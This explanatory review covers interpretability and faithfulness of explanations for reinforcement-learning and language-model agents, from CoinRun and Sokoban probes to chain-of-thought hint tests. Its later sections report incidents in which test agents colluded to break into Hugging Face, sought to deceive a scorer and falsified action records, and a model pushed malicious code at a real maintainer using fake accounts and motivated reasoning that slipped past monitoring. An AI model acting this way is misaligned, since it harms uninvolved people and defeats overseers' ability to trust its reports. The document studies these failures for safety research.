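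Agents can learn other wrong goals. An agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze went to a yellow gem 89% of the time when it had to choose between the gem and a red line. Another agent earned rewards for opening chests with keys. It had trained where keys were scarce, and when keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect more than it could use.

The researchers also compared the CoinRun agent's policy with its value estimate. On 950 images, the estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, whether or not a coin was visible. They then made the end wall permeable. The estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent kept going right and passed through in all 114 runs where it reached the wall. The same training had produced a policy of moving right and a value estimate that was higher at the wall, so explaining the agent's movement by its value estimate would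 have been wrong.

Inspecting the network might have given a warning. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, report evidence that the internal state of their CoinRun agent does not represent the coin. Such an agent has little basis for recognising that the coin has moved. They wanted the agent to ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations, but with methods that relied on its internal state, it asked only after it had made mistakes.

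Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect them wherever they appeared. Developers can vary training this way only if they know which feature to vary.

### Pong agents that follow the opponent

In the Atari version of Pong, the computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) measured a correlation of 99.6% between the vertical positions of the opponent's paddle and the ball. An agent can therefore play well by following the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

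They discovered this with an agent whose decision rules people can read. Software extracts the objects on the screen and calculates relations between them, such as distances. A small neural network learns to act on these relations, and VIPER then turns the network into a decision tree. In one situation, the tree based its move on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

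Delfosse and colleagues tested whether ordinary neural agents did the same by making the opponent invisible while it continued to play. The agents' scores dropped to the level of random play. Saliency maps had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked like a sensible basis for playing Pong. The researchers repaired the readable agent by removing the opponent from its inputs and retraining it. It then played well whether or not the opponent was visible.

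Delfosse and colleagues describe the fault as previously unknown, but *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already suggested that agents trained against a ball-tracking opponent use the opponent's paddle as an extra cue to the ball's position.

A missing paddle also makes the image unfamiliar, which could by itself disrupt a network. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, therefore emphasise a variation in which every object stays visible but the opponent stands still after returning the ball. The agents play worse in this variation too. The researchers built more than 224 variations of Atari games, most of them simplifications, and tested people on 15. People scored higher on 13 of these, while even IMPALA, the most robust of the standard neural agents, lost more than half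 its score on 10. These drops show that agents often rely on something other than what the task requires, but identifying it takes further investigation in each case.

### Plans in a Sokoban agent

An agent's actions can also depend on what it plans to do later. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for such plans in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent is model-free, meaning its designers gave it no separate model for predicting the results of its actions. Its network, called a DRC, has a memory and repeats its computation three times before every move.

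The researchers defined two concepts for each square of the board: the direction from which the agent will next enter it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either is labelled "never" if the event doesn't happen. They recorded 3,000 episodes and labelled the squares according to what the agent went on to do. Linear probes predicted both concepts far better from the network's activations than from the board itself. The researchers needed this comparison because a probe might predict an obvious route from the board alone.

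The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets before the agent had moved. Some paths grew forwards from boxes and others backwards from targets. Sometimes the agent started with a short, blocked route and replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, the predicted paths became more accurate.

The researchers then tried to change the agent's plans in levels with a short and a long route. They added the probe's weights for "never" to squares on the short route, and its weights for a direction towards the long one. At the network's last layer, this made the agent take the long route in 98.8% of cases and push a box along it in 80.6%. Random changes of similar size did so in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases. The result for boxes is more convincing, because the effect of random changes on the agent's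 own route varied widely, with a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points.

This matters for safety mainly because a supervisor could read a plan before the agent carries it out and stop an irreversible push. However, the decoded plans often contained flaws, such as a missing arrow, so a safe-looking plan would not guarantee safe behavior.

### How the network builds its plans

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) explains much of the mechanism in another DRC agent for Sokoban. The agent's three layers have a total of 96 channels, each a grid with one activation per square of the board. The researchers inspected every channel by hand and found that 59 store planned paths. For example, a high activation at one square in such a channel might mean that a box on that square will move right.

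The network builds a plan in four steps:

1. It marks possible first moves next to boxes and possible last moves next to targets.
2. Its weights extend these marks square by square, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it.
4. When two paths compete for a square, the stronger one suppresses the other.

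Taufeeque and colleagues confirmed the last step by removing the connections between two competing channels, after which both paths stayed active. They also erased the information that channels carried over from earlier steps. Doing this to the 59 path channels lowered the rate of solved puzzles by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Doing it to a random 37 of the path channels still lowered the rate by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

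Changing these channels directly made the agent take a different action more often than changing activations along a probe's direction did.

| Planned movement changed | Using channels | Using a probe |
|---|---|---|
| Box | 86.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent | 53.2% | 20.7% |

They explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan, as a probe for pedestrians might give weight to stripes. Their conclusion that probes find a "predictive, not causal" representation is too strong for boxes, where the probe did almost as well.

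The agent usually takes the shorter of two routes because the two ends of that route meet first, and the researchers used this mechanism to make it choose a longer one. The path channels do not represent how many points a route loses, so the agent is not comparing penalties, as one might assume from the 0.1 points it loses with each step in Sokoban. That mistake is harmless in Sokoban, but an engineer who made it about a self-driving car might expect a higher penalty for long routes to change the car's choice immediately, when it would do so only after retraining.

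### Driving and robot policies in 2026

In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied probes to driving policies, including one trained with reinforcement learning on up to 10,000 recorded traffic scenes. In simulation, this policy covered an average of 99% of the distance to its goals. The probes predicted where the car and the vehicles around it would be one to four seconds later.

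In near-collisions, the policies often formed predictions about the critical vehicle too late. When the researchers corrected the predictions inside the network, the car's planned path, as decoded by another probe, became safer. This comes close to showing that the car planned badly because it had mispredicted another vehicle, which is what an accident investigator needs to know. But a safer decoded plan does not prove that the car would have avoided the crash. A linear probe can also miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form.

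Jeon and colleagues also removed surrounding vehicles at random. The policies drove worse, even though fewer vehicles should have made driving easier. This suggests that the policies had learned to rely on irrelevant vehicles, much as the Pong agents relied on the opponent's paddle.

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) studied robot policies that take camera images and written instructions as input. These policies learn largely from demonstrations rather than rewards, but the same question applies of whether the robot reaches for an object or for the place where the object used to be. They recorded a policy's activations during one task and inserted them while it performed another. One policy, π0.5, repeated the movement from the first task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, although other policies did so much less consistently.

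Researchers moved an object 10 to 15 cm from where it had been when they recorded a real robot arm's activations. When they inserted the recorded activations, the arm closed its hand at the old position in all 50 trials, even if that spot was empty or held a different block. It would therefore be wrong to say that those activations made the arm reach for the block. All five policies with language input encoded their instructions, but four relied more on the image than on the instructions whenever the scene made the goal clear. An engineer who only decoded the instruction from the activations could wrongly conclude that the robot was following it.

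### Choosing concepts and repeating the work

A probe can find only concepts that somebody thought to label. If the car's engineers probed for pedestrians, vehicles and traffic lights, they would learn nothing about stripes. Sparse autoencoders can find features without labels. These networks learn to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large set, and people then try to name the features. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) points out a drawback, which is that discovered features, unlike those chosen in advance, can't be checked against a known correct answer. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) matches discovered features with events in the robot's behaviour, and warns against assuming that the features will correspond to clean concepts.

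An autoencoder can reproduce a network's activations with high numerical accuracy and still lose information the agent needs for its task. When Grant and colleagues averaged π0.5's activations over a sequence of planned actions, the autoencoder reproduced more than 95% of their variation. But when these reconstructions replaced the original activations, the robot's success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, because the averages no longer distinguished between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task.

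An intervention, like blurring an image, can put the network in a state that no real situation would produce. Taufeeque and colleagues reduced this risk by erasing only a channel's memory and recalculating the rest from the previous observation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that adding a direction has effects that depend heavily on the layer and the strength of the change, and can unintentionally activate a correlated feature elsewhere in the network. If engineers added a "pedestrian" direction to make the car brake more, they might hide the car's reliance on stripes without removing it.

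The most detailed results also come from small networks. Hilton and colleagues used five convolutional layers instead of the usual twelve, partly to make the features easier to find, and could interpret only one layer well. Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 of their 96 channels. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a few other agents, but it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. According to the November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside*, such analyses can scale poorly, and an intervention that works on one model may not work on another.

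Some of what researchers learn about one network carries over to others. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main mechanisms in four other networks trained from different random starting points, with the help of a simple automatic labelling method. But those networks all had the same design and were trained on the same game. If a manufacturer retrained its car with a new camera, its engineers would have to check again which activations responded to stripes and whether changing them still made the car brake.

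## Reasons given in words: language models as explainers and as agents

A passenger in a self-driving car expects an explanation in words, so a list of activations is of little use to them. Language models can explain the decisions of another agent, such as the car, or their own decisions when they are the agent. A model that explains the car's decision played no part in making it, so it needs a source of information about how the car decided. A language-model agent often writes out its reasoning before it acts, so the text can be part of how it decides, but the text can also omit the factor that determined the decision.

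### Rationales learned from people

Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues produced their 2018 rationalisations for an agent that plays Frogger, a video game in which a frog crosses a busy road. They recorded people thinking aloud as they played and matched each remark with the situation and the player's move. They then trained a network like those used to translate between human languages to turn the agent's situation and action into a similar remark. People found these explanations more satisfying than the alternatives in the study.

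Drivers recorded thinking aloud at crossings would say that they braked for the pedestrian. A model trained on these remarks to explain a self-driving car's braking would give the same reason whether the car responds to people or to the crossing's white stripes, because the remarks contain no information about the car's own network.

Today's language models write far better, but they have the same problem if they see only an agent's behaviour. *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning* (Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Lu and colleagues in which language models struggled to infer an agent's policy or intentions from a record of its actions.

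### Explainers that run tools

*TalkToAgent* answers a user's typed questions about an agent's actions by running explanation tools on the agent. A language model called the coordinator picks the tool for each question. If the user asks what the agent reacted to, the tool estimates Shapley values. If the user asks what the agent expects, the tool simulates the future and splits the rewards by component and by time. For a "why not" question, it simulates the alternative. A second language model, the explainer, describes the resulting chart in words, and three more write, check and repair any code the tools need.

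The system also accepts vague alternatives, such as what would have happened if the agent had been more conservative. It turns the agent's actions aₜ into altered actions a′ₜ:

a′ₜ = a′ₜ₋₁ + α(aₜ − a′ₜ₋₁)

The actions change more gradually than the agent's own when α is below 1 and overshoot them when α is above 1. Suppose an agent raises a pump's voltage from 2 to 6 volts in one step. A conservative version with α = 0.5 would raise it to 4 volts, and an aggressive one with α = 1.5 to 8 volts.

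This definition works for pumps but could be dangerous for a car. If the car brakes hard for a pedestrian 6 m ahead, the "conservative" alternative would brake half as hard at first. A passenger who asked what a more cautious car would have done might see a simulated collision and conclude that caution causes accidents. The explanation should therefore include how the system interpreted "more cautious".

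In tests on a system of four connected water tanks, the language model GPT-4.1 matched 96.7% of questions to the right tool. The paper assessed only qualitatively whether the explainer then described the tool's output correctly. The explainer receives background knowledge about the system and is instructed to relate its text to that knowledge. This makes the text more useful to an engineer, but it also lets the model fill gaps with what usually happens. For example, if the Shapley values gave a pedestrian and white stripes equal credit for braking, a model that knows why cars normally brake might write mostly about the pedestrian.

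### How accurate the texts are

Belouadah and colleagues measured the accuracy of such texts for agents that balance a pole on a cart or land a spacecraft. They asked language models to explain an agent's action, given the state, a description of the task and a list of attributions. They computed the attributions with integrated gradients, the method that Hilton and colleagues used on CoinRun. Human raters scored each text for soundness (consistent logic) and fidelity (in this study, agreement with the attributions).

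The researchers compared three ways of producing the explanations. When a model wrote its explanation in one go, it often made reasoning errors, even though the instructions warned against common ones. In the second method, the model criticised and rewrote its explanation several times, a language model scored each version, and a search algorithm returned the best. This improved the soundness of the larger models' explanations by an average of 23% and their fidelity by 17%. Smaller models gained more from the third method, further training on good explanations, which improved soundness by 58% and fidelity by 52%.

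A language model's grades for the texts agreed closely with those of the human raters, with a rank correlation of 0.88. Automatic grading makes large tests practical, but both kinds of grader check the text against the attributions that the writing model was given. A perfect fidelity score means that the model reported those attributions correctly, even if the attributions themselves were misleading. The search method also awarded up to two points for fluency, which makes a text more convincing but no more faithful.

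### When an agent writes before it acts

A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes before its answer or action. The model produces it one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one), and each new token depends on everything before it. Developers often train these models with reinforcement learning that rewards the result, such as a correct answer or a working program, whatever the chain of thought says. If x is the situation, c the chain of thought and a the action, the probability of the action is

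p(a | x) = Σ p(c | x) × p(a | x, c)

where the sum runs over every chain of thought the model might write. The formula allows the text to influence the action, but it doesn't say by how much.

Suppose an agent that is short of disk space writes "This file is a temporary copy, so I can delete it" and then deletes the file. The sentence may have caused the deletion, in which case the agent would have kept the file if it had written that this was the only copy. Or the sentence may only accompany the deletion, because the agent deletes the largest file whatever it has written. The sentence may also be a justification, which the agent wrote to make deletion look acceptable after something else, such as a reward for free space, had favoured it.

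Engineers can investigate this by editing the text. They replace "temporary copy" with "only copy", let the agent continue from there, and see whether it still deletes the file. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic cut chains of thought short and inserted mistakes into them. The text's effect on the final answer varied greatly from task to task.

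A hint test changes the agent's situation instead. Suppose the agent deletes the file in 5 of 100 runs. The engineers add a note saying that an automatic checker awards points for free space, and the agent now deletes the file in 65 of 100 runs. The note caused about 60 of these deletions. If the chains of thought mention the note in only 15 of those 60, they omit a cause of the action in the other 45.

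Both tests can be positive at once. The note may lead the agent to write that the file is temporary, and that sentence may lead it to delete the file. Editing the sentence would then prevent the deletion, which shows that the text was a step in the decision. But the text would still mislead as an explanation, because the agent wrote the sentence to get the points, not because it had checked the file.

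### Measurements of chains of thought

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models from early 2025 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged using the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so in 25% of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

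Researchers trained a model with reinforcement learning on questions where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned the full reward. The model learned to take the hint in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six training environments it mentioned doing so in fewer than 2%. Reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks made chains of thought more faithful at first, but faithfulness levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

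These percentages describe models that are now old, and the test makes omission easy because a model can copy a hinted answer without writing anything down. An agent that works on a program for hours has to keep track of its plan somewhere, so the plan is likely to appear in the text. The agent may still leave out its reasons for considering the plan acceptable, since it can carry out the plan without them.

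*Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents* (Admoni, 2026) describes a measure that needs no planted hint. It calculates how much each part of the input affected a language model's decision and how much each part affected the explanation, then compares the two. If "free space" mattered most for the deletion but "temporary" mattered most for the explanation, the explanation scores badly. In a large benchmark, this score was largely unrelated to the models' accuracy, so a model that performs well doesn't necessarily explain itself well. Comparing the order of importance was more reliable than comparing the exact amounts. Further training improved the scores without harming performance.

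The measure is limited because it may capture self-consistency, a problem Admoni acknowledges for many such metrics. A decision and its explanation can depend on the same parts of the input even if the explanation describes the role of those parts wrongly.

### Cars that give reasons

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) is a driving model that writes a short reason and then plans a path. It is trained on recorded manoeuvres linked to their causes in the scene, such as slowing down because a pedestrian is about to cross. Reinforcement learning then rewards good paths, reasons that another AI model grades highly, and agreement between path and reason. To check agreement, software translates the planned path into simple manoeuvres, such as slowing down or turning left, and compares them with those in the written reason. The model earns a point for agreement only if both speed and steering match.

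This stage of training improved the graded quality of the reasons by 45% and their consistency with the manoeuvres by 37%. Consistency helps a safety driver, who can take over if the car announces that it will keep its speed towards a pedestrian. If the model wrote "slow down" and the car then accelerated, the explanation would be worse than none.

But a reason can be consistent with the car's action and still be wrong. Suppose a car responds to white stripes rather than to people. At every marked crossing, it writes "pedestrian ahead, slow down" and slows down. On an unmarked street with a pedestrian 6 m ahead, it writes "road clear, keep speed" and drives on. The text matches the path in both cases, so the car gets the point each time. The grader that judges the reasons would penalize "road clear", but only if the training scenes include people on unmarked streets. If people and stripes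 always appear together in training, all three rewards would be as high for this car as for one that responds to people.

Engineers could apply an edit test here as well, replacing "road clear" with "pedestrian ahead" to see whether the planned path changes. If it did, they would know that the text affects the path, but not what led the car to write "road clear". They could investigate that by changing the simulated street, for example by painting stripes on it.

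### Why OpenAI's agents joined a break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) tries to explain why the 700 joined. METR, an independent evaluator, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. They had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and about 1,300 records of individual runs with full chains of thought.

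The agents had to retrieve a piece of data from a program by using one specified weakness. The benchmark's developers had unintentionally made this impossible for an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs. The agents soon found a way to work out the data without using the weakness, but they believed that an automatic scorer would read the records of their runs and reject an answer obtained that way. They therefore looked for ways to deceive the scorer and hoped that Hugging Face's systems would contain information about it.

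OpenAI's scorer did not check the records. According to METR, the agents could have got full marks by submitting the data they had already worked out. Their mistaken belief is therefore essential to the explanation. It appears in what the agents wrote, but nobody could have discovered it from the attack itself or from the reward, which would have favoured submitting at once.

To find out what individual agents were trying to achieve, METR had AI models read the records of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label every reason that seemed to play a part.

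| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

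Most agents had several labels, so the table can't show which reason was decisive. When METR's AI models had to choose a main reason for each agent, they chose understanding the scorer for about 60 agents and obtaining solutions or records for about 30. According to METR, these two reasons are often hard to tell apart, because an agent might seek the record of another run to learn how the scorer had treated it. METR therefore concludes only that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by understanding the scorer.

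The figure of 21 may understate how much the agents did for each other. Some carried out experiments that risked ending their own run, because the results would help others. Taking such a risk is better evidence of a motive than making a remark. However, many of these agents thought they could no longer get a passing score, so they had little to lose. One OpenAI researcher also noted that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. They may have treated messages from other agents as instructions, a possibility METR did not have the scope to investigate.

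There is more direct evidence that the agents knew they were exceeding their task. Many wrote that the attack was out of scope, and METR found no case in which an agent concluded that it was an intended part of the task. These searches covered only 10 to 30 records. Ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did. Among the exceptions, one agent declined to take part, another continued but avoided deleting or restarting anything, and a third vetoed another agent's plan to email a dataset's owner for access, because it considered this unwanted contact or social engineering. A more typical agent gave its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

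That sentence may be a cause or a justification, and METR could not tell which from its data. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated, so METR could not query it to test whether an agent would still join if the sentence were removed or if the agent were told that its task was possible. METR also had few agents that stayed out to compare with those that joined. Of 533 agents active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined.

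At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in falsifying the records of their actions, and about 7% of the records contain small falsified entries. But the agents didn't seem interested in altering their chains of thought, although a scorer with full access would have seen those too. METR suggests that this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought. The agents' lack of interest makes their chains of thought more credible, because if they didn't expect anyone to read their reasoning, they had little reason to write it for an audience.

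The analysis also depended on a model's explanations, because METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. The same model was behind about 5% of the agents, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. In one case, an agent submitted malicious code under a harmless description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make the deception clear. METR had no time to check the labels in detail and could not rule out that the model had lied. Readers can be fairly confident that interest in the scorer was widespread, but the split between 60 and 30 is a rough estimate.

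### Replaying a decision with different facts

Later in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, had its own incident. During a cybersecurity test with internet access, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project maintained by a real person uninvolved in the test. It also created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. The attempt failed, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm.

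During the attack, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as "personas" in the exercise. This suggests the innocent explanation that it mistook real people for simulated ones. In its first report, UK AISI was "uncertain to what extent the model recognised" that the targets were real. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the passage on his blog.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested the innocent explanation by replaying the decision. In long tasks, software regularly replaces a model's history with a summary to save space. The researchers took the summary from just before a key step in the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real. They either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another program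 simulating the outside world, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. With about four, it answered more often than not that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. If a mistaken belief had caused the attack, correcting it should have stopped the attack.

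The researchers then added a section to the summary that explicitly told the model not to attack. It still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. They find this concerning, although they note that such limits would usually come from the user or the developer's instructions, not from a summary. The other 22 runs show that the model did respond to the summary's contents, so it can't have attacked in the earlier runs simply because it ignored the additions. The prohibition usually prevented an attack, whereas facts about the victim had not. However, the summary still contained the 16 earlier additions, so the experiment doesn't show what effect the prohibition would have had alone.

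### Reasons that all point the same way

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined how Mythos 5 arrived at the claim that the maintainer was simulated. The project contained a file with instructions for AI coding assistants, and the model often inferred from this that an AI was running the project. But many human programmers use such assistants, so the file is weak evidence of that. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and counted how often models used them when they had to say whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 used them more often than any other model tested.

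Every invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Ordinary carelessness should sometimes have produced a bad argument that the maintainer was real. Because the errors all favoured continuing the task, they look more like justification than carelessness, and the researchers think their evidence supports the hypothesis of "motivated reasoning". Here the term describes a pattern of arguments in the text that lead to the conclusion that the current approach is safe and acceptable, whether or not the model has feelings about the outcome.

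Models explicitly reasoned about harm to real people or systems in 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. An investigator who read only the chains of thought would therefore find no stated reason for disregarding the victim in many of the attack runs.

Mythos 5 was not the only model whose answers and actions differed. Six of the seven models tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. When the researchers instead asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

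This result suggests that asking an agent about an action afterwards may not reveal why it acted. Given the same summary, the same model carried out the attack while working but described it as harmful when questioned. Its answer was correct but did not reflect the process that produced the action. The researchers suggest that Mythos 5's safety training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they would need detailed information about the training to find out.

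The victims in the replays were simulated, a weakness the researchers could not entirely remove, and a model that suspected this would have had some reason to continue. The researchers excluded GPT-6 Astra from this part of the study because it recognised the simulation too often. For Mythos 5, a correct suspicion is less likely to be the whole explanation, given the one-sided arguments and its behaviour in the original incident, where the maintainer was real. The replays give strong evidence that telling the model the facts would not have stopped it, but weaker evidence about why.

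### Anthropic's assessment

Anthropic investigated the same incident and published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on the same day. It found unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of UK AISI's 43 test runs with Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both groups found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. The two groups shared their findings while they worked, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate investigations would be.

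In an earlier analysis of other incidents, Anthropic identified two recurring problems in its models: biased reasoning, in which a model disregarded or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. A model with only the first problem would stop once it accepted that a person was real, but a reckless model might carry on even then. In its replays, UK AISI found both bad arguments and attacks without any mention of harm, so one label is unlikely to fit every run.

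A chain of thought that justifies an attack can also mislead the systems meant to catch it. Järviniemi and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that its monitoring software would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in an earlier incident, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look acceptable. An overseer who reads "the maintainer is part of the exercise" in a chain of thought has to check whether that is true before relying on it.

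According to XenoSpectrum, the two organisations disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised that they were being evaluated. Anthropic's later model Opus 5.5 never attacked in UK AISI's replays of the incident. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because its reasoning more often included the possibility that its alignment (whether it acts as intended) was being tested.

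The practical difference is large, because a model that refrains only when it suspects a test may still attack outside one. Reading the chains of thought can't show whether suspicion caused the restraint, since a model that mentions a test might have behaved well anyway, and one that doesn't mention a test may still have detected it. Researchers would have to change how much the model suspects a test, for example by making the simulation more realistic, and see whether the attacks return.

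## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation can match an agent's action but misstate its cause. For example, a car that writes "pedestrian ahead, slow down" and then slows down may be responding to white stripes, not the pedestrian. A saliency map, a decision tree or a list of expected rewards can be wrong in the same way. Researchers test an explanation by comparing it with what the agent does, removing the things it marks as important, scrambling the agent's network, or planting a fault and checking whether the explanation reveals it. Each test catches some unfaithful explanations, but an explanation that passes all of them can still be wrong.

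### Agreement with the agent

The simplest test counts how often an explanation predicts the agent's action. For a surrogate π̂ that imitates a policy π, the fidelity on a set of test states S is

F = (1 / |S|) Σ 1[π̂(s) = π(s)]

where the term in brackets counts 1 if the two actions match and 0 if they don't. The surrogate that always keeps its speed, for example, was right in 9,900 of 10,000 states and wrong in all 100 near pedestrians. Its fidelity is 99% overall but 0% on the states that matter most.

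Engineers can correct for this by giving each state a weight w(s):

F_w = Σ w(s) 1[π̂(s) = π(s)] / Σ w(s)

The result depends heavily on the weights. With the HIGHLIGHTS importance scores as weights, 5 at the crossing and 2.5 on the open road, the surrogate still scores 98%, because ordinary states outnumber dangerous ones by 99 to 1. The engineers could instead weight each state by how much the choice of action can change the probability of a collision. If that is 0.3 near a pedestrian and 0.001 elsewhere, the score drops to 9.9 / 39.9, or 25%.

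These risk estimates shouldn't come from the agent, whose values may leave out the danger. Reporting a separate score for dangerous states is often clearer.

A high fidelity score can mean very little. In *ReShap*'s tests on Ms. Pac-Man, one agent took the same action throughout, so every surrogate matched it trivially. Closer agreement also doesn't guarantee a similar reward. For one Lunar Lander agent, a decision tree chose the network's action in 78% of states but earned only 46% of its reward, while a logistic regression agreed in 73% of states and earned 198%. *ReShap* therefore treats reward as the main measure and fidelity as a secondary one. This makes sense for replacing the network, but a surrogate that earns twice the agent's reward is a poor guide to why the agent does badly.

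Even perfect agreement between an explanation and an agent's decisions doesn't show why the agent made them. In all 1,000 test situations, the rule "brake for any pedestrian closer than 9 m" matched the decisions of the car that responds to stripes.

### Removing what the explanation names

*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual way to test whether an explanation is faithful. Researchers remove the features, states or data points that the explanation marks as critical and measure how much worse the agent performs. They can also remove the uncritical ones, which should make little difference. D'BEAST applies the same logic to training experiences.

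Testing an explanation by measuring the agent's performance can give a different result from measuring its action. At the first junction in the road-sign example, hiding the sign can change which way the car turns without changing how soon it arrives. A test based on performance would then wrongly reject the explanation that the car turned because of the sign.

Removing a feature also means putting another value in its place. Suppose an explanation correctly says that a car braked because of the pedestrian's distance. If the engineers remove the distance by setting it to 0, the input now describes a pedestrian touching the bumper. The car still brakes, so the correct explanation fails the test. If they set the distance to 100 m instead, the car keeps its speed and the explanation passes.

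Replacing part of an image, like blurring patches to make a saliency map, can produce a frame unlike any the agent saw in training, and that unfamiliarity alone may change its action. Engineers could retrain the network on altered images, but then they would be testing a different agent. Where a simulator exists, they can edit the scene instead of the image, as Atrey and colleagues did.

In their 2021 comparison of saliency maps for Atari agents, Huber and colleagues measured how much it matters what replaces the hidden pixels. They used black in one version of the test and random noise in another. In both, they started with a completely hidden frame and uncovered about 1.2% of it at a time, beginning with the pixels that the map ranked highest. If the map is right, the agent's output for its original action should recover quickly.

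One test in Pac-Man hid pixels and measured how much better the chosen action was than the state's overall value. SARFA made its maps by hiding pixels with black, and they came first when the test also used black. When the test used noise, they came last and did worse than a map of random numbers. When SARFA used noise to make its maps, they came first in the noise test and fell to about the level of the random map in the black test. The tests mostly rewarded maps made by hiding pixels in the same way as the test did, which has nothing to do with how the agent plays. No method did well in every version of the test.

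### XRL-Bench and later benchmarks

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *XRL-Bench*, offer a standard set of removal tests. Their benchmark covers six games, from Cart Pole, whose state has four numbers, to a commercial basketball game with 520. It compares seven attribution methods on numerical states and five on images. The researchers set the features that a method ranks highest to zero and check how often the agent still takes the same action, then do the same with the lowest-ranked features. In two further tests, they add a little random noise instead and measure the average change in the network's output:

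E[|f(x) − f(x′)|]

where x is the original state and x′ the noisy one. They repeat each test for different numbers of features and combine the results. Four of the methods scored as follows in Lunar Lander:

| Method | Same action, top features zeroed (lower is better) | Same action, bottom features zeroed (higher is better) | Output change, noise in top features (higher is better) | Output change, noise in bottom features (lower is better) |
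|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.116 | 0.693 | 5.258 | 4.895 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.203 | 0.618 | 5.930 | 4.375 |
| TabularLIME | 0.323 | 0.472 | 6.179 | 3.755 |
| Blurring | 0.382 | 0.353 | 4.847 | 5.528 |

TabularSHAP, the researchers' own method, estimates Shapley values for a set of decision trees that imitates the agent. It clearly beats TabularLIME when features are set to zero, but clearly loses to it when noise is added to them. The blurring method does badly in every comparison. Adding noise to the features it ranked lowest changed the output more than adding noise to those it ranked highest.

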